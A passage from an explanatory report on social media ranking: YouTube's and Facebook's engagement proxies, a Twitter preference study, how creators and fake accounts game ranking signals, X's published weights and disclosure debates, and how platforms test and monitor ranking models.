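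YouTube's watch time metric dealt with thumbnails that misled people into clicking, but critics inside and outside the company said it favoured outlandish and offensive videos, as Fortune (2019) reported. By then YouTube was working on a replacement called "quality watch time", but had not decided how it would work.

Goodrow conceded in 2021 that not all watch time is equal, and gave his own late nights of random videos as an example. By his account, YouTube adopted a survey that asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and it counts the time they spent watching as "valued watchtime" only if they give the video four or five. Because most people never answer, engineers train a model on the responses to predict how everyone else would have rated each video. They test its accuracy on responses kept out of the training data.

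Star ratings didn't solve the problem either. Goodrow pointed out that a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube therefore has human evaluators judge whether news and information videos are authoritative or "borderline", and trains another model on their judgements to score videos across the whole site. These scores can override clicks, watch time and surveys. For news, YouTube has thus partly replaced measures of what viewers value with its own editorial judgement.

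### Facebook's points for meaningful interaction

Facebook had a similar worry about passive viewing but chose a different proxy. In January 2018 it announced a new approach to its News Feed. Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, wrote in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing* that the aim was more connection with people and less solitary consumption of media.

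Internal documents leaked in 2021 show another motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. The company responded with a metric called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), which gave points for each interaction that a post attracted.

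| Interaction | Points at launch |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on the documents, gives the multiplier as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Metz puts replies to event invitations at 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz list some at five and others at 30.

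A comment counted as significant if it contained at least five different words or symbols, so a five-word insult scored the same as a five-word condolence. Even from a stranger, a significant comment scored 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, nine times the basic value of a like. Close friends comment on each other's posts, but getting strangers to argue doesn't make anyone closer.

Facebook's data scientists had just over a month to choose the weights for likes, reshares and other interactions. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries and combined the answers with earlier experiments. Many respondents put a low value on having their posts reshared because they saw resharing as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends. At launch, a reshare with no added text still counted as much as five likes. Metz quotes an outside researcher who objected that the documents mention no questions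 about the content of posts or comments.

The change worked by the company's own measures, at least at first, and helped both interactions and daily user numbers. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had predicted. However, a 2019 note seen by Metz lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the gains. By early 2019, the ranking team had concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased the number of sessions.

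Evidence of harm appeared within months. In repeated surveys during the summer of 2018, many users said that their feeds had got worse. That November, an internal analysis found that links to BuzzFeed, an online publisher, attracted more clicks when the comments beneath them were more negative, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites. One BuzzFeed post about white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people criticising the publisher or arguing about race. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative.

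Facebook's surveys and click data support the complaints from BuzzFeed and a political party, and the company had no motive to invent that evidence. The complaints alone would be weak evidence, because BuzzFeed wanted to regain lost traffic and a political party has every reason to blame an algorithm for its own hostility. A spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed, which is true but doesn't address whether the formula made the feed angrier.

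Facebook was slow to correct the weights. By 2019, data scientists had found that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*. A proposal that year to lower the weight of reactions failed at the last moment, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. Facebook cut the angry reaction to 1.5 points and then, in a change planned for around October 2020, to zero. Metz quotes a planning document in which staff discussed with the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. The same set of changes stopped counting single-character comments.

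A larger fix targeted "downstream MSI", a boost for posts that Facebook predicted people would comment on or share further along a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this boost for civic and health information helped limit false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. The integrity team wanted to extend it. After a meeting with Zuckerberg, the team's leader wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing but had said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." A fix to the proxy metric could therefore launch only if it didn't materially reduce that same metric. In August 2021, Facebook announced wider tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political content.

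### What Twitter users said they wanted

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked Twitter users directly about their preferences. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person and hid them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed.

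Each participant then rated all of these tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged the slant, any hostility towards an opposing group, and how the tweet made them feel about their own side and the other side. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

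The table gives the difference between Twitter's ranking and the chronological feed in standard deviations, which measure how widely ratings varied within the chronological feed.

| Rating | Difference under engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
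| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Readers preferred the ranked tweets overall, but only by a tiny margin, and for political tweets they preferred the plain chronological selection. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with engagement ranking. A company looking only at time spent would have missed the dissatisfaction with the ranked political tweets.

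Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed by giving each tweet 1 point if the reader wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not. They kept the ten highest-scoring tweets from each person's pool of about twenty. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the one Twitter's ranking produced, and it made readers happier.

The new feed was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It was less hostile because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed at roughly the same level. Readers' feelings about either group did not differ significantly between the new feed and Twitter's. Asking people what they want can thus produce a calmer feed that seldom contradicts them. Milli and colleagues also tested a variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile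 tweets. It greatly reduced hostility without the extra concentration of like-minded content, which suggests that this drawback can be avoided.

Each person's set had only twenty tweets, about half of them already chosen for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to choose from. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. The study captured a single moment, so it can't show whether the changes in feeling lasted.

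### The case for engagement

Long-term retention is a better reason for companies to rank by engagement than selling more advertisements today. Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, interviewed Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote a paper that grew out of a closed workshop with staff from several large platforms. Stray said that engagement ranking is good for long-term retention, and that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it.

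In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a user who keeps coming back expects to be no worse off for it. But a user whose visits are worth 1 returns just as dependably as one whose visits are worth 20. Retention can therefore show a platform that a feed has become intolerable, but it is a much weaker guide to how good the feed is.

Stray also argued that some departures from ranking by engagement end up increasing engagement. In a 2019 experiment, Facebook removed the quality signals from some users' feeds, including predictions of clickbait, and those people used the platform less. In Goodrow's history, YouTube similarly claimed that demoting tabloid-style videos raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months. Ravi Iyer, the other co-author and a former Meta employee, said that the benefit in Facebook's experiment took two years to appear. His spoken account is unclear about which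 way the figures moved at first, but he made the practical point that it is hard to persuade a team to accept worse results now for a gain in two years.

Platforms can ask people what they value instead of inferring it from engagement, but answers are scarce. Social Media Today reports that YouTube sends out millions of surveys a month, while Goodrow says its system learns from over 80 billion signals a day. The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. User controls can't make up for the missing answers, because only 1% or 2% of users touch them, according to Stray.

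In practice, ranking by surveys means ranking by predicted survey answers, so Goodhart's law applies again. The videos with the highest predicted star ratings will include those that the model overrates most. YouTube's check against withheld responses can catch poor predictions, but it can't detect when a satisfied viewer would have been better off sleeping, or correct for people who never respond. If creators learn that a certain kind of uplifting ending earns five stars, they will presumably use it more. Regulators who set targets for safety figures face a similar problem.

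Surveys and engagement metrics go wrong in different ways, so platforms have good reason to collect both, even if the survey covers only a small and imperfect sample. If a person binges on videos and then rates them two stars, the platform can infer from the watch time and the ratings together, but not from either alone, that the person spent a lot of time on videos they didn't value much.

### Beyond engagement in 2026

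Most large platforms had added signals other than engagement long before 2026. Stray dated the end of pure engagement ranking to about 2014 or 2015. His examples of other signals were LinkedIn's predictions of whether a post shares knowledge or advice, and Facebook's survey question about whether a post is good for the world. Facebook and Instagram also put a small X on posts. Clicking it removes the post and signals to the system that the user didn't want it. People use the X far more than other controls, and it agrees well with what they say in surveys. Twitter's Community Notes, a scheme for user-written corrections, uses another signal, approval from people who usually disagree with each other.

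Two other platforms at the workshop said privately that they, like Facebook, had reduced the role of engagement for political content. Stray couldn't name them, so outsiders can't check this.

YouTube currently aims to give users long-term value, which it judges by whether they return and feel the service was worthwhile. Todd Beaupré, its senior director of growth and discovery, said this in a September 2026 interview summarised by PPC Land. He said that no single metric indicates value well, and that the weight each metric deserves varies between people and even for the same person. Time spent may count for more on a television, and a like or dislike for more on a phone, where tapping is easy. Surveys help separate time people valued from time they spent waiting for a payoff that never came.

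This is a more sensible objective than minutes watched, but it is almost impossible to verify because YouTube published no weights or results, and one of its own employees conducted the interview. A formula that changes by person and device may track what people value better than Facebook's table of points did, but readers of the leaked Facebook documents could at least see that a stranger's insult earned more points than a like.

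Engagement remains central to ranking. Iyer said in 2024 that it still supplied the dominant terms, and most of the actions in X's 2026 formula are forms of engagement. The European Commission now objects to the use of viewing time itself as a signal in its provisional case against TikTok. YouTube replaced the dislike button on Shorts with a heart in June 2026, which leaves viewers with one fewer easy way to signal that they didn't want what they had just watched.

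## Who games ranking signals, and what limits it?

All the failures described so far can happen even if nobody cheats. But people also learn what a ranking system rewards and change their behaviour to match. Creators and sellers tailor content to the ranking formula, commercial operators manufacture engagement, and ordinary users click, or avoid clicking, to steer their own feeds.

### When does gaming pay?

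Researchers study these responses as strategic classification, a theory that Hardt and colleagues formalised in 2016. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) describes their version as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a move and the other responds. Here, the platform commits to a scoring rule. Each creator then learns or guesses the rule, and changes whatever it measures if

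value of a better ranking > cost of the change

The 2016 version assumed these changes never affect quality. According to *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025), Kleinberg and Raghavan later studied people who can also respond by genuinely improving. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) counts a response as improvement, not gaming, only if it changes the true quality as well as the score.

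In a hypothetical case, a video platform promotes every video that scores at least 70 points, and promotion is worth £100 to the creator. Better research and editing cost £4 per point. Bait costs £2 per point and doesn't improve the video. The platform then learns to discount the comments that bait attracts, which raises the cost of bait to £6 per point.

| Starting score | Cost of improving to 70 | Cost of bait at £2 a point | Creator's choice | Cost of bait at £6 a point | Creator's choice |
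|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | £80 | £40 | Bait | £120 | Improve |
| 30 | £160 | £80 | Bait | £240 | Give up |
| 10 | £240 | £120 | Give up | £360 | Give up |

The creator who starts at 50 could always improve, but chooses bait while it is easier. The platform only has to make bait harder than real work, not impossible.

*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) finds that a firm that foresees these responses also sets stricter thresholds, which push people to improve. That result depends on the costs. If the platform above raised its threshold to 80, the creator at 50 would have to spend £120 on improvement to earn £100, and would give up.

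The platform also has to know which features make a video good, and often it doesn't. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) argues that a decision-maker can find out by watching how people respond to what it rewards. For example, if creators make longer videos because the platform rewards length, but survey ratings stay flat, then viewers probably never valued length itself.

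### Creators and the price of a reply

X's documentation from early 2026 left out its ranking weights, but the company published them that August. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* listed the main ones.

| Predicted action | Weight | Compared with a like |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 1 |
| Repost | 1 | 2 |
| Reply, quote or share by direct message | 5 | 10 |
| Follow | 8 | 16 |
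| Block | −31 | −62 |
| "Not interested" | −43 | −86 |
| Mute | about −59 | −118 |
| Report | −234 | −468 |

Each weight multiplies a predicted probability, so a 1% chance of a report lowers a post's score as much as a 47% chance of a reply raises it. Friendly and furious replies get the same weight.

Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* describes a study of 715 American users of X. Participants answered a questionnaire on 19 basic values and installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds. X's ranking was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with the values they reported. This effect was stronger for Democrats, and the researchers don't yet know why. Replies made up under 7% of interactions, but Ziv Epstein, one of the researchers, saw some evidence that the system learns more from them than from more common actions.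 The study measured what the feed amplified, not how creators responded, but creators who check their own reach could easily notice that provocative posts reach more people.

X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, agreed that angry replies had been the largest cause of ragebait. He said that X had since multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by friends, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. X has not published data to support these claims, but the fix makes sense because it rewards conversation between people who know each other.

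X also acts directly against engagement bait. By July 2026 it was using Grok to remove accounts from its creator revenue-sharing programme if they solicited engagement, according to *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026). In November it added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. *X AI Algorithm Update*, Mick's reading of the code as an outsider, quotes X as saying that a labelled post gets no credit for predicted replies. X now checks the labels on the top 200 candidate posts for a feed, but Mick couldn't see the final switch, so is only guessing that the penalty is live.

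### Mass-produced content

Generative AI makes it cheaper to try to game ranking signals. Suppose that one video in 1,000 becomes popular and earns £50, so the average video earns 5p. If each video cost £5 to make, producing them would lose money. At 1p each, someone can make 100,000 videos and expect a profit of £4,000. No single video has to game the ranking system, because the platform gives new items some chance of being seen. This exploration traffic helps neglected items escape the popularity loop, but it also gives junk an audience, and honest newcomers have to compete with that junk for a limited number of trial showings.

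Search engines also face mass-produced content. In March 2024, Google introduced a policy against "scaled content abuse", which covers large numbers of pages made mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or software write them. In April, Google said its changes had cut low-quality, unoriginal content in results by 45%, but outsiders can't check that figure.

Google's companion rule against "site reputation abuse" targets third-party pages that exploit the reputation of a well-ranked site, such as voucher pages on a newspaper's website. Publishers earn money from such pages, and in November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google was unfairly demoting them. Google replied that the rule protects users from spam and that a German court had already rejected a similar complaint. Because the rule depends on why a page is on a particular site, it will stop some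 of this exploitation but can also demote a voucher page that readers find useful.

### Fake and coordinated engagement

Click farms profit from ranking systems that reward early engagement, such as X's. On Mick's reading, X briefly shows some new posts from smaller accounts to strangers, and early likes help decide which posts it picks. A few fake likes at that point could therefore matter more than thousands on a post that is already popular.

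Mass-producing content also makes fake engagement more effective. The music service Deezer reported in June 2025 that fully AI-generated tracks drew only about 0.5% of its streams, but that up to 70% of those streams were fraudulent. A fraudster who spreads fake plays over thousands of mass-produced tracks can collect royalties without making any one track look suspicious. Deezer's figure includes only the fraud that its own detection methods can find.

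A single fake account is easy to create, but making a thousand of them look independent is much harder. They tend to act at the same moments and on the same targets, and few real people follow them. X's reputation score, TweepCred, is based on who follows an account. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) explains that TweepCred applies PageRank, the method of scoring web pages by the links they receive, to the network of who follows whom. An account scores well if other high-scoring accounts follow it, and loses points if it follows far more accounts than follow it back. Bots that follow only one another therefore have little reputation to pass on to each other. However, accounts that X has flagged as verified start with the maximum weight, so the score's reliability depends on how well X verifies accounts.

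The law can also discourage gaming. Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission rule has banned businesses from knowingly buying or selling fake followers and views to exaggerate their influence.

### Users who steer their feeds

Someone who watches one video about a plane crash may scroll past the next, despite being curious, to avoid a week of similar videos. Users can also influence their feeds by giving explicit feedback. The Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that Twitter's 2023 formula put a high weight on predicted negative feedback, so people could improve their feeds by spending a little time marking what they didn't want.

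Platforms have begun to invite users to shape their own feeds. In October 2025, the head of Instagram presented a test feature for tuning them by topic. Vicente (2026), in *Why do our algorithms want to talk to us?*, doubted a claim that the feature could reduce doomscrolling, since a well-tuned feed might draw people in further. She offers no data, but her doubt fits the model of the guest and the chips, in which a feed can become more engaging without becoming more worthwhile.

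Someone who skips a post about a plane crash to influence their feed changes the signal without changing their interests, which formally counts as gaming. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* cites an argument that this kind of control over a decision rule can be legitimate, which seems right when the feed is supposed to serve that person. Gaming that harms other people is different. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a patient who exaggerates symptoms so that a hospital's model will classify them as high-risk and they will get extra follow-up care. If places are limited, another patient does not get that care.

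Steering becomes hostile when users try to change what everyone else sees. After X's January 2026 release, users complained that shared block lists could cut the reach of targeted posters, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*. The large negative weights make this a reasonable worry. But the formula uses a prediction of how each viewer will react rather than penalizing a post for each tap, as Mick notes of "not interested". A campaign would therefore have to shift the model's predictions for people who aren't part of it.

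### What the defences cost honest creators

Every defence listed below also affects people who never cheated.

| Defence | How it limits gaming | Likely harm to honest creators |
|---|---|---|
| Costlier signals, such as replies between mutual followers or time spent reading | Makes interest more expensive to fake | Newcomers have no network, and short posts take little time to read |
| Weighting by account trust | Makes new fake accounts nearly worthless | Genuine new accounts look much like fake ones |
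| Delayed rewards | Gives the platform time to find fakes before it grants reach or money | News goes stale, and small creators wait for income |
| Demotion | Removes the payoff from bait and spam | Detectors mislabel some honest posts |
| Changing the formula | Makes old tricks obsolete | Amateurs must relearn rules that professionals track full-time |

A signal that takes effort to produce helps only if it is harder to fake than to earn honestly. In October 2026, X announced models that better predict how long people will look at a post and that find posts people read to the end. The Tom's Guide article *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* objected that an outrageous claim or a drawn-out story can hold attention as well as a useful explanation can.

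The clearest example of harm from trust weighting is X's "fast reply spam" label, which targets replies sent within seconds to a post that didn't mention the replier. For 30 days, the recipient gets no notification of the reply, and the reply stays out of the For You feed. Accounts that X already trusts, or that have enough followers, are exempt, so the burden falls almost entirely on small accounts, according to Kahawatungu's *X Algorithm Update*. X's test initially did not exempt people who quickly answered replies to their own comments, so ordinary conversation could have triggered the label. X added that exemption about a week later, according to Mick.

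When most posts are honest, even a fairly accurate detector can demote more honest posts than bait. Suppose that 10,000 posts in a million are bait, and that a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It flags 9,000 bait posts and 19,800 honest ones, so about 69% of the posts it demotes are honest. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's 2025 code contains labels for "slop", "spam" and "low quality" but no definitions, because Grok assigns the labels out of public view. People outside X therefore can't work out the real error rate from the code.

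Delaying rewards probably works better for payments than for reach. A platform can hold back a month's payment while it checks for bots and still pay genuine creators in full. But a post about a local flood is useless if the platform holds it back for a month.

Changes to the formula are easy to misread because the effect of a weight depends on its size relative to the others. If a platform doubled every weight, the order of posts would stay the same. Mick tracked X's weight for "not interested" from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December, and described the change as a larger penalty. The weight of a like also rose over that period, from 0.5 to 0.708. One predicted "not interested" therefore cancelled about 86 likes in August and 79 in December, so the penalty became slightly smaller relative to likes.

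### Does publishing the rules help manipulators?

Platforms often give gaming as a reason for secrecy. Twitter did so in 2023 when it withheld most of the training code for its safety models. In August 2026 X published code for ranking and filtering, reportedly 10 to 15 times as much as in its previous release, but left out the systems that use Grok to predict rule violations. According to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, the company said it wanted to stop bad actors from bypassing its rules. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2023 analysis, gaming is a risk but doesn't justify secrecy, because platforms can detect gaming and design ranking systems that resist it. The analysis adds that this is harder for a company that has let go of as many engineers as Twitter had.

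X's releases offer a rough, unplanned test of how disclosure affects optimisation, and disclosure clearly makes it faster. Within days of the August release, Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, passed on tips for working within the system. By the end of the month, Houghton (2026), in *X Opens Algorithm*, had published a version for musicians and marketers. By December, Mick was using an AI model to read every release and could publish an analysis within about a day.

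It is much less clear that disclosure makes feeds worse. VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* (2026) offered businesses five strategies in January, when the weights were still secret. The ragebait Bier describes also predates X's publication of the weights. Facebook's formula was confidential in 2018, yet a Polish party's social media team still noticed that negative posts did better. Creators can see their own reach, so anyone who posts often and keeps records could already learn much about the weights. Publication probably helps most those who lack the means to do this.

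X's later crackdown on bait also doesn't show whether publishing the weights produced more bait. It might have, since the labels arrived three months after the August release, but X was already removing bait accounts from its revenue programme in July. X could test this by comparing the share of bait posts before and after the release.

The benefits of disclosure are easier to document. The 2023 code revealed that Twitter multiplied paying subscribers' scores by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. The company had advertised priority for subscribers' replies, but not this boost for their ordinary tweets. The Knight First Amendment Institute warned that a fourfold score doesn't mean four times the reach, but users could now see that money affected ranking. Bekavac and Mayer found that these explicit boosts no longer operate in the 2025 code. The ranking model still uses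 verification as an input, but the code doesn't show whether it raises or lowers a post's score.

Their audit also shows how little a partial release can reveal. They started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back through about 615,000 lines of code, but had to stop at 13 places where running code depends on something that X had not released. All 30 ranking weights had a default of 0.0, with the real values stored elsewhere. Old code also complicated the audit, because 36 references to missing settings belonged to 2023 software that the 2025 feed no longer used. X had made substantive updates in July 2023 and September 2025, contrary to Social Media Today's statement that it never updated the original release.

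Even complete numbers can be misreported. Bekavac and Mayer report that a reply was worth 27 likes under the 2023 weights, half the figure the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics reported. Business Today gave two values for copying a post's link, 80 likes and 40 likes.

The case for secrecy is strongest for detection rules, because a spammer who knows the exact threshold knows how far they can go without being caught. Disclosing ranking weights gives away less, since creators can largely infer from their own results what the platform rewards. X seems to follow this distinction. It discloses the fast-reply label and its consequences but not the number of seconds that triggers it. Bekavac and Mayer agree that fully disclosing moderation rules would help coordinated groups evade them, but point out that outsiders can't judge whether any particular omission is justified. They recommend giving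 auditors access to the prompts and the stored labels, because Grok might label the same post differently on a second run.

Honest creators need a way to find out that they have been labelled more than they need to know the threshold. X's pilot tool, Under the Hood, lets selected users check the labels on their account and recent posts. It is open only to accounts at least a year old with at least ten posts in the past month. Those limits make it harder for spammers to use new accounts to test what triggers a label, but they also exclude genuine newcomers, who are among the people most exposed to the fast-reply rule.

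## How do platforms monitor their own ranking models?

Platform staff can log every score, experiment on millions of users and reverse a change that goes wrong, while creators on X can at most check the labels on their own accounts and posts. Outsiders know about this internal monitoring mainly from papers that companies chose to publish, which tend to describe methods that worked. Leaked documents and court exhibits show more of the disagreements, but only at particular moments.

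### One change, from proposal to launch

A change to a ranking model typically goes through the stages below, although companies may skip or combine some of them.

| Stage | What the platform does | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test | Runs the new model on stored data | Poor predictions and coding errors | How people react to a feed they haven't seen |
| Shadow run | Lets the new model score live requests without showing anyone its rankings | Crashes, delays and odd scores | Any change in behaviour |
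| A/B test | Shows the new ranking to a random share of users | Quick changes in measured behaviour | Slow effects, spillovers and anything unmeasured |
| Launch review | Weighs the results and decides | Conflicts between metrics | Harms that no metric covers |
| Holdout | Keeps some users on the old version for months | Slow and cumulative effects | Changes that reach both groups, such as what creators make |
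| Rollback | Restores the old version | Whether the problem goes away with the change | Effects that outlast the change |

*Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes most of this sequence for one change to the system that ranks candidates for employers on the job site Indeed. In the old version, a language model assessed a candidate against each of the employer's requirements separately, and a formula added up the weighted results. In the new version, a smaller language model grades each candidate from 1 to 5. The ranking uses the average grade implied by the model's probabilities, so a candidate with a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5 scores 4.4.

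The team first tested the model on data from a later period than its training data, then simulated the whole search process. For three of the four relevance measures, the simulated gains were close to those in the later A/B test. The exception was the share of poor matches from the jobseeker's point of view, which fell by 46.7% in the simulation but only 19.7% in the A/B test. The simulation left out a final reordering step, which might explain some of the gap.

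New models at Indeed also go through a 48-hour shadow run. For the A/B test, the team randomised employers instead of accounts, because an employer with several accounts could otherwise have seen both versions.

A language model supplied the relevance grades for most of the training and test data, so a good offline score partly measured how well the new model agreed with that language model. Wang and colleagues therefore gave most weight to employers' behavior. The share of suggested candidates that employers kept rose by 7.07%. Applications from jobseekers rose by 5.68%, but the confidence interval ran from zero to 11%.

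Google's search ranking may have had a similar problem. Slides from its antitrust trial, published by the U.S. Department of Justice (2023), list several ranking components that Google trained or tuned on human quality ratings, under the description "teaching to the test". According to the slides, this made Google's lead over Bing on those ratings larger than its real lead. That was an argument in a lawsuit, not a neutral finding, but any company that judges a model by the scores it was trained on risks overestimating the model's quality.

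After launching its new ranking model, Indeed still uses the old formula whenever the model fails to produce a score. Over seven days, the new model produced a usable score for about 99.8% of requests. If Indeed didn't track this rate, a growing share of employers could be getting the old ranking while staff believed the new model was running.

Removing a ranking change doesn't necessarily undo its effects. In the sleep-reminder experiment, late-night use was still higher weeks after the platform removed the ranking bonus. Luo and colleagues conclude that even a temporary campaign can act as a training signal, so platforms should judge campaigns by their long-term effects on the whole system.

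### Guardrails and the launch decision

A lax guardrail passes a change if the test finds no statistically significant drop. A strict guardrail passes it only if the test rules out a drop larger than the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.5%, and a small test estimates a drop of 0.2%, give or take 1%. The real drop could be as large as 1.2%, so the change fails the strict guardrail, but it still passes the lax one.

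Spotify uses strict guardrails, according to *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024). These need large tests. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of clearing each of five independent guardrails, it has only a 33% chance of clearing all five. Spotify corrects for this when it plans a test. Here, raising the chance for each guardrail to 96% would raise the combined chance to about 82%. The paper reports that experimenters hesitate to add some guardrails because they would need too many users. Teams are therefore probably most likely to leave out guardrails for rare harms, which need the largest samples.

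Many changes launch as "neutral", meaning that the test showed no clear effect on a metric. *Neutral Is Not Free* (2026) proposes judging these launches by expected loss, which is the average possible drop when any improvement counts as zero. In a simple version, a test that estimates no change has an expected loss of 0.04% if its standard error is 0.1%, and 0.20% if its standard error is 0.5%. Under this rule, a team gains nothing by running a small, noisy test. The paper also proposes that central boards set the rules, which would judge a launch either by its worst guardrail or by the weighted sum of its losses.

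A change that trips a guardrail can still launch. *AgentX* (2026) describes an industrial recommender in which software agents evaluate the tests. If a change trips a guardrail, it goes to human reviewers, who can approve a moderate decline if the gain is large enough. Most guardrails apply only within one area of the business. This avoids blocking useful changes over irrelevant metrics, but harm in another team's area could go unnoticed.

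Some tests do measure both harm and engagement. The leaked plan for Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* covered three ways to slow the spread of reshared posts in countries at risk of violence. It assigned 3% of users to the three changes and 1% to a control group for a month. The team planned to measure inflammatory content and misinformation, as well as sessions and MSI, Facebook's engagement score. According to the plan, Facebook's classifier for civic content had poor coverage in many of these countries. If the harm measures relied on similar classifiers, they probably missed a good deal of harmful content there too.

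Even after testing, reviewers have to decide how much engagement to give up to reduce harm. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, refused to launch a fix that materially reduced meaningful social interactions (MSI). The company faced a similar choice over Project Daisy, which hid like counts. Internal tests found that it benefited teenagers' well-being but reduced revenue and engagement, according to the Shorenstein Center's *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023). Companies also make launch decisions for political reasons. According to an internal post from August 2019 described by Gizmodo, Facebook dropped an update favouring high-quality news to avoid accusations of anti-conservative bias.

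Reviewers also can't weigh effects that nobody measured. An internal Google slide lists 18 aspects of search quality, from freshness to social fairness, with the comment "Capturing everything in a metric is tough!"

### Watching a live model

After launch, automated checks look for drift, a change in a model's inputs or scores since some reference period. One common measure is the population stability index (PSI). Analysts sort scores into bands and compare each band's current share, a, with its earlier share, e:

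PSI = sum over all bands of (a − e) × ln(a / e)

If half of all videos used to score above 0.5 and 60% now do, the population stability index (PSI) is 0.04. If 75% now do, it is 0.27. Solozobov (2026) notes in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that companies often treat 0.2 as the alarm level, but that this rule of thumb has no theoretical basis or known error rate.

Solozobov tested drift checks on about 590,000 payment transactions, some of them fraudulent, after artificially changing the data. The checks caught every case in which the inputs had shifted, but missed the cases in which the inputs looked the same and their relationship to fraud had changed.

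A platform that monitors only its ranking model's inputs and scores can miss a fall in user satisfaction. For example, viewers might keep clicking on celebrity videos while enjoying them less, which would change neither. A platform soon notices when its click predictions fail, because clicks arrive within seconds, but it may not learn that satisfaction has fallen until it runs a survey. False alarms are also likely, because an event such as a World Cup could shift millions of scores even when nothing is wrong with the model.

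To estimate exposure to harmful content, a platform can sample views at random and have reviewers label them. If 5 of 10,000 sampled views show harmful posts, the estimate is 0.05%, but the true figure could plausibly be between 0.02% and 0.12%, so a doubling from one week to the next would be hard to confirm. The estimate also doesn't show whether the harmful views were spread evenly across users or came mostly from a few teenagers.

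Meta's *Integrity holdouts* describes a way to measure how much enforcement reduces exposure to rule-breaking content. Meta delays action on a small sample of this content for up to seven days and compares it with content it acts on immediately. It never delays action on the most severe violations, such as child exploitation imagery. Because the method measures only the effect of enforcement, it can't show how ranking treats unpleasant posts that break no rule.

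Surveys are too imprecise to check most individual changes. If 10,000 people with a change and 10,000 without it respond, and about 70% are satisfied, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 1.3 percentage points. A change that lowers satisfaction by half a point would usually go undetected, although ten such changes would lower it by five points. To detect the combined effect, a platform can withhold many changes from one group of users and compare their survey responses with everyone else's. Facebook may have done this, since Gizmodo's directory of leaked documents includes one called *Surveying The 2018 Relevance Ranking Holdout*.

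### Correcting the logs for exposure

In the earlier example of two equally appealing items, A got 80 clicks from 800 impressions and B got 20 clicks from 200. Inverse propensity weighting corrects for this by dividing clicks by the probability that the system would show the item:

A: 80 / 0.8 = 100

B: 20 / 0.2 = 100

Each item would be expected to get 100 clicks if it had all 1,000 impressions.

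A plain click rate would also have shown that A and B were equal. The weighting is more useful when a model picks who sees an item, for example when it shows a drama mostly to drama fans.

| Group | Users | Chance of seeing it | True click rate | Observed clicks | Corrected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drama fans | 1,000 | 0.9 | 20% | 180 | 200 |
| Everyone else | 1,000 | 0.1 | 4% | 4 | 40 |

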